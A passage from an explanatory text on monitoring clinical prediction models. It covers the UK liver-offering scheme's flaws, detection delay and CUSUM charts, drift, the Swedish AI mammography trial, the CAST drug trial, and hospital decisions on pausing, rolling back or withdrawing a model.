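The sum here is weighted, as in a logistic regression. Suppose both models use the same weights and a patient's sum is 0.5, so that e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. If baseline survival to five years is 40% in the non-cancer model, her predicted survival is 0.40^1.65, or 22%. If the baseline is 70% in the cancer model, her predicted survival is 0.70^1.65, or 56%. A cancer diagnosis would more than double her predicted chance of surviving without a transplant, but comparing the two models' weights would not reveal this.

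The real cancer weights looked sensible. A larger tumour, more than one tumour and a higher blood level of a tumour marker each raised the predicted death rate, although chance could explain each of these effects. The problem was the baseline, which the statisticians had estimated from only 660 cancer patients, with very little data beyond two years.

Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether those patients were younger or healthier than the rest. The agency's tables show that they were older (median age 58, compared with 53) but had much better liver function. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 in the other group.

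A second 2021 paper from the agency, also titled NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives the results of rerunning a year's allocation with different versions of the models. Each rerun covered 1,194 patients and about 556 livers:

| Version | Deaths or removals because of worsening illness | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 49 | 26 |
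| Same, but 2011 as the cancer baseline year instead of 2009 | 50 | 104 |
| Recommended update | 48 | 82 |

Cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list but came first for only 5% of livers under the existing scheme. Changing only the baseline year for cancer quadrupled the number of livers for which they came first. Across all 14 versions the agency tried, this number ranged from 13 to 131, while deaths and removals stayed between 42 and 52. The versions would have looked similar to anyone judging them by total deaths, even though they would have sent livers to very different people.

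The tables didn't make the effect of age clear either. In the non-cancer model, age had two terms. One multiplied the death rate by 0.85 for each year, which makes getting older look protective. The other, for age squared, worked in the opposite direction, but the table rounds it to 1.00, which could mean 1.0015 or 1.0025. At 1.0015, a 60-year-old's predicted death rate would be less than half that of a 30-year-old with the same results. At 1.0025, it would be more than six times as high.

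An auditor could have found both problems without reading the weights by using a changed-fact test, which here means entering the same patient with and without cancer, or at 30 and at 60, and comparing the scores. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, used a web app that calculates the score, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison, to find out how the scheme treated people her age. NHS staff had repeatedly told her that she would not understand the algorithm.

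### Replies, corrections and a review

The scheme's defenders replied to the critics in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, Raj and colleagues wrote that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer can come back. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. According to another letter, MELD, the American score that some critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. The commenter added that the UK's previous system was also a statistical rule.

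Cancer recurrence is a good reason to predict shorter survival with a transplant, but it cannot explain why the scheme predicted longer survival without one. Stable liver function might explain some of that longer predicted survival, but the agency's own working group had concluded in 2021 that the scheme gave cancer patients too little priority.

The agency updated the models on 4 October 2022. Its working group had recommended using patients from 2006 to 2016 and dropping inputs that were not statistically significant. It also wanted to replace the baselines for survival on the list with curves based partly on published studies, since the registry had so little data beyond two years. The group expected this to move livers towards older people, because cancer patients tend to be older. Its simulation shows the shift:

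| Age | Share who had a transplant, 2018–19 | Share with the recommended update |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 63% |

The correction for cancer patients made things worse for a group that patients had been worried about since 2015. The working group mentioned this shift and accepted it as a result of treating cancer patients more fairly.

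In the updated model that the group recommended, being an inpatient multiplied the predicted death rate on the waiting list by 0.55, so a patient ill enough to be in hospital would have seemed to need a liver less. In the old model the multiplier was 0.98, which made almost no difference. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, inpatients may have survived longer because of the care they were getting. In May 2023, after the scheme's monitoring committee discussed the issue, the agency set the inpatient weight to zero, which removed its effect on the prediction.

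According to the British Liver Trust, a wider review followed in 2025 to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review from that September, describes the draft's main recommendations. The new scheme should score patients by need, including quality of life where possible, and should not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients should be able to appeal, and there should be a tool for calculating their scores. Patients with certain diagnoses, including cancer, could get extra points by a standard rule instead of depending on a separate model.

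These changes would help younger patients, but they would harm older ones if the survival predictions are even roughly right. A score that ignores age would treat a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same blood results as equally urgent, so more of the older patients would die waiting. Transplant programmes in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries already accept this, since their scores do not give priority by age.

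PSC Support also complained that changes to the scheme, agreed more than five years earlier, had still not taken effect. In December 2025, Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 critique in *The Lancet*.

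## How long a harmful pattern takes to detect

Detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful pattern and its detection by monitoring. Staff usually keep using the model during that time, so a longer delay affects more patients. The UK's liver-offering scheme ran for about three years before its working group acknowledged the problem with cancer patients.

Nobody can detect the harm until it occurs, and it may take minutes to occur for a drug reaction or years for a missed cancer. Someone then has to record it where the people monitoring the model will see it. Enough cases have to build up to distinguish the harm from chance. Finally, someone has to trace the extra cases to the model and rule out other causes, such as a new surgeon, a faulty batch of catheters or a change in how staff code complications.

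### One extra complication per hundred patients

Suppose a model affects the care of 40 patients a week and raises their risk of a complication from 2% to 3%. The hospital compares them with an equal number of similar patients from before it had the model. A standard formula gives the number of patients it needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

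The 1.96 sets a 5% two-sided error rate, so if the model made no difference, the hospital would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise of this size, at 80%.

At 40 patients a week, the hospital needs about 95 weeks to treat 3,800 patients, and the model will cause a complication in about 38 of them. If the complication appears a year after treatment, the hospital has to wait another year for the last patients' outcomes. It treats about 2,080 more patients in that year, and the model causes a complication in about 21 of them. The table adds invented figures for recording the outcomes and tracing the cause.

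| Part of the delay | Weeks | Patients treated | Extra complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering enough patients | 95 | 3,800 | 38 |
| Waiting for the last outcomes | 52 | 2,080 | 21 |
| Recording them | 8 | 320 | 3 |
| Tracing the cause | 12 | 480 | 5 |
| Total | 167 | 6,680 | 67 |

After more than three years, the hospital would still have had a one in five chance of missing the problem.

A larger harm is much easier to detect. If the model doubled the risk to 4%, the hospital would need only about 1,140 patients in each group, which it would reach in about 28 weeks. There would be 23 extra complications by then, compared with 38 for the smaller harm, so a small harm can injure more people than a large one before anyone notices it.

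### Small subgroups and widely used models

If the model harms only a tenth of the patients, the hospital sees four of those patients a week and needs about 950 weeks, or 18 years, to see 3,800. Few hospitals would keep the same version of a model that long.

Monitoring only the overall average would take even longer. The complication rate for all patients would rise from 2% to 2.1%, and the hospital would need about 315,000 patients in each group to detect that increase, which would take 150 years. Checking the subgroup separately is much faster, but someone has to think to do it.

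Ten hospitals that pooled their records could reach 3,800 patients in under ten weeks. Pooling would not reduce the number of patients needed, so about 38 of them would still have an extra complication. If the complication took a year to appear, the ten hospitals would treat 20,800 more patients in the meantime, and the model would cause another 208 complications. Pooling is also difficult when each hospital uses a different version of the model or a different threshold. For example, health systems with locally trained copies of Epic's sepsis model would combine records from several different models.

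### Cumulative-sum charts

A hospital would not want to wait 95 weeks before looking at its results. But if it ran an ordinary significance test at five evenly spaced points, each with a 5% error rate, its overall chance of a false alarm would be about 14%. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for repeated checking. It came from manufacturing, and Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, explain how surgeons can use it. For the hospital in the example, it works like this:

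1. Choose the normal complication rate (2%) and a harmful rate worth detecting (3%).
2. Start the total at zero.
3. After each patient with a complication, add ln(0.03 / 0.02), or 0.405.
4. After each patient without one, add ln(0.97 / 0.98), which lowers the total by 0.0103.
5. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
6. If the total passes a chosen limit, raise an alarm.

Each patient's score reflects how much more likely their outcome would be if the complication rate were 3% rather than 2%. The scores of about 40 patients without a complication cancel out the score of one patient with a complication. With a limit of 3, ten complications among 110 patients would be enough to trigger an alarm. A 2% rate would produce about two complications in a group of that size.

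Resetting the total to zero in a CUSUM chart prevents a good period from hiding a bad one. A simpler chart adds up the difference between observed and expected complications without ever resetting. If a hospital had ten fewer complications than expected last year, that chart would return to zero only after ten more than expected. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, found in simulations that a CUSUM chart was much better at detecting changes than the simpler chart. They also warn that combining results over long periods before looking at them can delay detection.

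A higher limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. These are approximate averages for the example, counted from a total of zero:

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Patients treated before a rise to 3% is detected | Weeks | Extra complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 years | 570 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.7 years | 980 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 years | 1,420 | 36 | 14 |
| 5 | 40 years | 1,870 | 47 | 19 |

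With a limit of 3, the chart takes about a quarter of the 95 weeks to detect the rise. Some of this gain comes from assuming the normal rate is exactly 2%. If the hospital had estimated that rate from 3,800 past patients, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 2.4%. At a steady 2.4%, false alarms would come about every 2,700 patients instead of every 9,700. In simulations, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) found that a chart reached its intended false-alarm rate as the baseline data grew.

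False alarms also add up across charts. A hospital that charted 20 unrelated complications, each with a limit of 3, would have a false alarm about every 12 weeks, and staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

*KAISEN* (2026) tested different alarm limits, each with 48 test runs, on a chart monitoring risk models for 16 diseases. Each run introduced a change partway through the data. With the lowest limit, the chart detected 41 of the 48 changes, after an average of 1.5 batches of data, but raised 59 false alarms. With the highest, it detected 38, after an average of 2.9 batches, and raised 11 false alarms. These averages leave out the changes that the chart never detected, so they understate how long detection took.

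### Adjusting a chart for patients' risk

A hospital that begins treating sicker patients will have more complications even if its care is just as good. The chart can account for this by using each patient's expected risk. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, designed a chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a newborn being in poor condition five minutes after birth. A rise from 2% to 3% is almost the same change in odds. With Cordier and colleagues' formula for risk adjustment, a chart designed for a 50% rise would score two patients as follows:

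| Expected risk | Complication | No complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.40 | −0.005 |
| 40% | +0.22 | −0.18 |

A complication in the high-risk patient counts for less because it is less surprising, and a good outcome counts for much more.

The expected risks must come from another model, which can also be wrong or out of date. Even with risk adjustment, a changing mix of patients can alter how often false alarms occur. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found fewer false alarms when patients' average risk was higher. If a hospital uses a chart to track a model's accuracy, treatment prompted by the model can also make alarms too frequent or too rare (*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, 2023).

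When outcomes may take months to appear, a chart can update continuously as complications occur instead of waiting until each patient's follow-up ends. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, developed such a chart that doesn't require the hospital to guess in advance how much the complication rate will rise, since a wrong guess can cause false alarms or long delays. On the Dutch register of joint replacements, it could detect problems sooner than other common charts. Detection still has to wait until complications happen and, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* notes, until the data are available.

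### Drift and the search for a cause

An alarm shows that outcomes have probably changed, but it doesn't show that the model caused the change. One possible cause is drift, a change over time in the patients, the records or their relation to outcomes that makes a fixed model perform differently.

Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. They distinguish drift by what has changed:

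- **Inputs.** De Vries and colleagues found that a software update to a mammography scanner altered its images enough to triple the number of women recalled for more tests. The AI model reading the images had not changed.
- **How common the outcome is.** The Covid-19 pandemic sharply increased pneumonia rates, which affected models trained on earlier patients.
- **How inputs relate to the outcome.** If doctors lower the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes, a patient with the same test result as before may now count as having the disease.

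Rotalinti and colleagues point out that different problems can produce a similar fall in performance, so a hospital can't identify the cause from the fall alone. A hospital that keeps dated records of scanner updates, new guidelines and model versions can check whether one of them coincided with the fall. It can also rerun the model on old cases. If the outputs differ from the originals, the model or the way the hospital processes its inputs has changed. If they are identical, the cause is probably a change in the patients, their records or their care. Comparing wards that use the model with similar wards that don't can help distinguish the model's effect from a change across the whole hospital.

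Drift can be too gradual to have an obvious starting date. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a study that followed seven kidney injury prediction models for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the worsening calibration. In another study, models for predicting deaths in Maryland hospitals remained effective for more than a year before their performance gradually declined.

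Language models can also change when their developers update them. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Language models can give different answers to the same question even on the same day, so an update may not explain all of these differences.

### Tests that need few or no outcomes

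A hospital has a model's inputs and outputs as soon as the model runs, so it can check them for changes long before it knows its patients' outcomes. Suppose the share of patients under 50 rises from 30% to 45%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each age in the old and new groups and finds the largest gap. With 400 patients in each group, a gap of more than about 10 percentage points is statistically significant. The gap at age 50 is 15 points, so the largest gap is at least that, and a hospital with 40 patients a week could detect the change after ten weeks.

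The change in age doesn't show that the model is harming anyone. The model may predict younger patients' risk well, and those patients may have fewer complications. With 100,000 records in each group, the test would flag a gap of less than one percentage point, which might not affect anyone's care.

A model can also become harmful without any change in its inputs. If surgeons switched to an implant that fails more often in patients with diabetes, a model trained on the old implant would underestimate those patients' risk. Their ages, blood tests and risk scores would look the same, so the problem would show up only in their outcomes.

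Checks on a model's outputs have similar limits. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) used a CUSUM chart to track how often a breast-imaging model gave a negative result. The chart signalled a sudden change of 1.5 times the measurement's standard deviation within an average of 5 days, with about 293 days between false alarms. For a model that normally called 80% of 40 daily scans negative, this would be a fall to about 70%. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, and a real fall could also occur because more of the women had cancer. Prathapan has also presented a tool that calculates the expected delay for the false-alarm rate a hospital chooses to accept.

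Another approach is to check a model with other models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a group of models that monitors software for detecting bleeding in the brain. This can work in real time, but models trained on similar scans may make the same mistake.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing separately for a change in the data and a fall in performance. The second test needs correct answers for at least some patients. To reduce the work, a hospital could ask doctors to check only the cases the model is least certain about, or use an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin, Li and colleagues accept that such substitutes can be inaccurate and become less reliable over time.

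Checking a sample works best when an expert can establish the correct answer immediately. Suppose software normally misses a visible bleed on 1% of the scans it calls clear. A radiologist who rereads 200 of those scans would expect to find about two misses, so finding ten would be a strong warning. An expert can't check a model that predicts death within five years this way, because it can take up to five years to learn whether each prediction was correct.

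### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) shows how much time can pass between an early measurement and the outcome that matters. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 had two readers. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk examinations.

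The main danger was that a single radiologist would miss cancers that two would have found. The best available measure of this was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of it. The researchers had to wait for these, so they published earlier measurements first:

| Published | Measurement | With AI | Without AI |
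|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancers found at screening, first 80,020 women | 244 | 203 |
| 2025 | Cancers found at screening, all 105,915 women analysed | 338 | 262 |
| 2026 | Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report the 2023 safety check. Screening usually found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3. It found 6.1. The check could rule out a fall as large as that, but a fall from 5 to 4 per 1,000 would have passed, even though it meant missing a fifth of the cancers usually found.

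The researchers had this first result within about two months of enrolling the 80,000th woman. By then, they could also show that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The regional cancer registry was slow to record cases, so they also checked the records of every woman recalled for more tests. Throughout the trial, they monitored the share of women recalled, because a fall could have been an early sign that radiologists were missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the higher number of cancers found was not yet statistically significant, and that the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

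By March 2025 the increase in detection was clearer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, with a similar number of false positives. Neither report could show how many cancers radiologists had missed, or whether the extra cancers would ever have made the women ill.

The interval-cancer result came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women enrolled. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could be due to chance, because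 the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the result met their standard for being no worse than two readers.

Sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms raises sensitivity but exposes the woman to unnecessary treatment.

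In Hernström and colleagues' study, the AI group had 23 more cancers that were still confined to the ducts or lobules of the breast, the type most likely to be harmless. It is somewhat reassuring that about half of these extra cancers were high-grade and that there was no increase in the lowest grade. Later screenings should give a clearer answer, because if AI mainly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

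The trial cannot yet show whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez describes lower mortality only as a potential benefit and notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes. Even much longer follow-up might not show whether it does. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI-supported screening reduced that number by a tenth. A trial would need about 744,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this one had about 53,000 in each.

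Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening, before that evidence is available. If women from both trial groups now have their mammograms read with AI, any difference in deaths between them will become even harder to detect. The software will also change. The researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms to test newer versions on them, but such tests cannot show how radiologists would have responded to the new versions' scores.

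### When a surrogate outcome points the wrong way

Cancers found at screening are a surrogate outcome, used in place of later illness and death. Lång and colleagues caution that breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not been convincingly shown to reduce interval cancers. Using a surrogate can shorten the detection delay by years, but it can also make a harmful treatment look successful.

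The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example from the 1980s. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. Doctors reasonably expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

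The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then gave those who responded either a drug or a placebo. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, they stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo. They stopped the third, moricizine, in August 1991 for the same reason.

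Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, so about 37 more patients died on the drugs than would have died at the placebo rate. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the results especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm.

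Extra beats were a sign of danger in patients who were not taking the drugs, but this did not show that suppressing the beats would reduce the danger. Similarly, the low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma did not show that asthma protected them. A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment improves it.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick takes the case as evidence that doctors should trust statistics on outcomes over reasoning about mechanisms, a view that supports London's argument for judging opaque models by their results. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also presents a reply from Bennett Holman, who thinks the drug industry's financial interests shaped the episode too much for it to support a general lesson. Whichever of them is right, the case supports trusting statistics only when they measure the outcome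 that matters, because doctors could also count extra beats accurately.

Doctors who prescribed these drugs outside the trial would have had great difficulty noticing the extra deaths. Some patients die after a heart attack whatever their treatment, and a doctor with 50 such patients would have expected about four deaths with the drugs and two without. The researchers could detect the difference because they had a placebo group and counted deaths. Counting only non-fatal problems such as heart failure would not have been enough, because these were about equally common in both groups.

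## Stopping or changing a model in use

Researchers in the heart-rhythm trial stopped the drugs once they had counted the extra deaths. Hospital staff usually know much less when a monitoring chart first raises an alarm. The alarm may be false, or the deaths may have another cause, and the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the model on new patients while staff investigate.

### How likely harm has to be

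Suppose a hospital thinks its deterioration model does one of two things. If the model works, it prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with the care they had before. If it is harmful, it causes 20. With p as the probability that it is harmful, leaving it on prevents this many deaths per 1,000 patients on average:

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

Switching the model off neither prevents nor causes deaths, so it has the same expected death toll as leaving the model on when p, the chance of harm, is one third. If p is higher, the hospital should switch the model off. Leaving it on would prevent four deaths on average if p is 20%, but cause five if p is 50%.

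The cutoff is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm. It is close to zero for a model with no proven benefit, such as the kidney-injury alerts. It also falls if the hospital thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Counting each death the model causes as two would lower the cutoff to 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%.

A hospital that waited for a statistically significant result could leave a model on long after it had become more likely than not to be harmful. But a single alarm may be too little evidence to switch it off. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models like this one are harmful, and that within a year a monitoring chart raises an alarm for 80% of harmful models and 10% of working ones. That makes 40 alarms for harmful models and 95 for working ones, so a model with an alarm has about a 30% chance of being harmful (40 in 135), just below the cutoff. If reviewers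 then found something in the patients' records that was twice as likely with a harmful model as with a working one, the chance would rise to 46%, above the cutoff, and the hospital should switch the model off.

In a real hospital, the 50 in 1,000 would be a guess, and the people who chose the model might well guess low.

### Fallbacks, reliance and pauses

Care does not always go back to what it was before the model. Nurses who have had alerts for three years may check patients less often, and some will never have worked without them. Another hospital might have a simple warning score ready to use instead. The cutoff depends on which of these applies:

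| After the model is off | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Switch off if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use another score that helps somewhat | 4 | 20% |
| Care returns to what it was before | 0 | 33% |
| Staff miss patients they used to notice | −5 | 50% |

The more staff rely on a model, the stronger the evidence of harm has to be for switching it off to be the safer choice. A hospital can make switching it off safer by having staff practise working without the model.

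A temporary pause can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 25% and the hospital expects to treat 11,000 more patients before it replaces the model. Leaving the model on throughout would prevent 27.5 deaths on average. If the hospital instead paused it for the first 1,000 patients, learned whether it worked, and brought it back only if it did, there would be a 75% chance of preventing 100 deaths, or 75 on average. With these numbers, pausing is better than continuing without investigating if the chance of harm is above about 4%.

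A pause has this advantage only if it reveals something the hospital could not learn with the model on. Staff can rerun old cases or reread scans whether the model is on or off, but switching off the alerts shows what happens to patients without them. Suppose 5% of patients die without the model, 4% with a working model and 7% with a harmful one. Comparing 1,000 patients from just before the pause with 1,000 treated during it would usually be enough to tell whether the model was working or harmful. A flu outbreak in the same weeks could spoil the comparison, so pausing the model on a random half of the wards would be safer, although it would take longer.

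Reliance on a model can also make it look more useful than it is when a hospital pauses it. If nurses have lost the habit of checking patients, more patients will die during the pause than before the hospital had the model.

### Raising the threshold or excluding a group

Raising the alert threshold is quick and needs no help from the vendor. It works if the harm comes from unnecessary treatment, or from so many alerts that staff ignore them. If the model is missing patients, a higher threshold makes the problem worse. Raising the threshold also doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so a model that underestimates the risk for people with asthma will do so at any threshold.

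Withdrawing the model for one group can be better than withdrawing it for everyone. In the earlier example of two wards, the alert cut deaths from 20% to 5% among surgical patients but raised them from 10% to 15% among medical patients. With 500 patients on each ward, 100 die if both wards have the alert, 150 if neither does, and 75 if only the surgical ward does.

But the harm on the medical ward might be due to chance. If the alert really lowered deaths there from 10% to 5%, withdrawing it would lead to 25 more deaths. Staff who work on both wards might also assume that a medical patient with no alert is safe, so the software should show that the patient has no score instead of leaving a blank. A change that helps one group can also hurt another, as when the recommended update to the UK's liver-offering models shifted livers from younger patients to older ones.

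### Going back or retraining

If the trouble began with an update, the hospital can return to the earlier version, but it must also restore the old threshold because the same score can mean something different in each version. The hospital may have had a good reason to replace the earlier version. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, for example, ranked patients less accurately than version 2 at every site in the four-system comparison. The records may also have changed since the update, leaving an input the old version needs missing or in different units. If the model is a language model that runs on another company's servers, the earlier version may no longer exist.

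Retraining fits the model to newer patients, but the model may have influenced what happened to them. In the earlier example, the alerts halved the risk of the 100 flagged patients, so a retrained model would stop flagging such patients and 20 more would die. A third version, trained on those deaths, would flag them again, and a fourth would stop. Every second version would lead to 20 more deaths, although every version would match its training records. Retraining would never correct the error in the intensive care score that led staff to withdraw life support. The new version would predict the higher death rate that followed, and the hospital would have no new records of such patients receiving full treatment.

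Developers can avoid this by training on patient records from before the launch, but those may be out of date. A hold-out group provides newer records, but fewer of them. Either way, trials of the original model provide limited evidence about the retrained one.

Withdrawing a harmful model entirely is the surest way to stop it, but its scores can still affect care afterwards. Old scores may stay visible in patients' charts, and another program may use the score as an input, for instance to decide which patients a pharmacist reviews. The hospital also stops gathering evidence that could help it decide whether to bring the model back, unless it keeps the model running with the alerts hidden.

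### Preparing before the launch

Most of these options depend on work done before the model goes live. One safeguard is a silent run, in which the model produces scores but staff do not see them. The FDA calls this "shadow deployment" and is considering it for testing generative AI devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A silent run can reveal missing inputs, poor calibration or too many alerts for staff to manage, but not how staff will respond to the alerts or whether their response will help.

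In a staged rollout, a hospital first uses the model in a few wards. This limits how many patients are exposed to a harmful model, but it also delays the benefits of a good one. Suppose a hospital has ten wards that each treat 100 patients a month, outcomes take six months to appear, and the hospital needs the outcomes of 1,000 patients to notice harm.

| | Launch on all ten wards | Start on one ward |
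|---|---|---|
| Time until the hospital has the outcomes | 7 months | 16 months |
| Patients exposed by then | 7,000 | 1,600 |
| Deaths caused if the model is harmful | 140 | 32 |
| Deaths not prevented elsewhere if the model works | 0 | 144 |

Starting on one ward saves 108 lives if the model is harmful and loses 144 if it works. On these numbers, it is better only if the chance of harm is above 57%, and a hospital that believed the risk was that high should not launch the model at all.

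Limiting patients' exposure to a faulty model is a weak reason for a very slow rollout when outcomes take months to appear. It is a better reason when faults show up within days, such as alerts that go to the wrong phone. A gradual rollout also lets the hospital compare wards that use the model with wards still waiting for it during the same months. Without that comparison, the hospital might never notice harm from the model. The comparison is fairest if the hospital randomly chooses the order in which wards get the model.

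Health services can also roll out tools in stages at the national level. Draft guidance in the UK would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*).

A stopping rule agreed before the launch makes bad results harder to explain away. It should specify the measurement, the limit, what happens when results pass the limit, and what would justify bringing the model back. A rule might require the hospital to pause the model within a day if a cumulative-sum chart passes 3, and to resume only after two doctors who did not choose the model have reviewed the deaths. A false alarm does less harm if the rule requires a pause instead of permanent withdrawal. The limit still has to be sensible, and the Swedish mammography trial's limit would have allowed detected cancers to fall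 by a fifth.

The hospital needs to log every score, along with the patient, the time, the model version, the threshold, the inputs and whether anyone saw an alert. Without the version, staff could not tell whether deaths rose before or after an update, and they would struggle to find the patients affected by a faulty version.

Someone must have the authority to switch the model off. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three powers: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. It also suggests drills to test whether the arrangement works. A clinician at the bedside needs to be able to override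 the tool at any hour. The decision to use it again might be better made by someone who did not buy the tool or campaign for it.

Schabacker also doubted that requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray offers much protection by itself. A brief glance may satisfy the rule, and the hospital won't know how often reviewers catch serious errors unless it checks.

### How many hospitals are prepared

There is little evidence on how many hospitals have these measures. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported formal, continuing clinician oversight of the model after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. This goes further than the evidence, because hospitals may have had arrangements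 the researchers did not describe, and 12 published projects are unlikely to be typical of all hospitals.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Asked whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how common such errors are. But the share who were unsure is surprisingly large for people whose job is to know about these errors, and a hospital cannot apply a stopping rule to errors that nobody records.

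Large teaching hospitals may be better prepared. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like hers scrutinise their AI tools closely. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but says that in her experience they do not always do so.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups urged the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association divides responsibility between doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). Developers know most about how a model works, but only the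 hospital can see how its staff use the model and what happens to its patients.

### What a US recall can do

A hospital can stop using a model without anyone's permission. Making other hospitals stop usually takes the manufacturer or a regulator.

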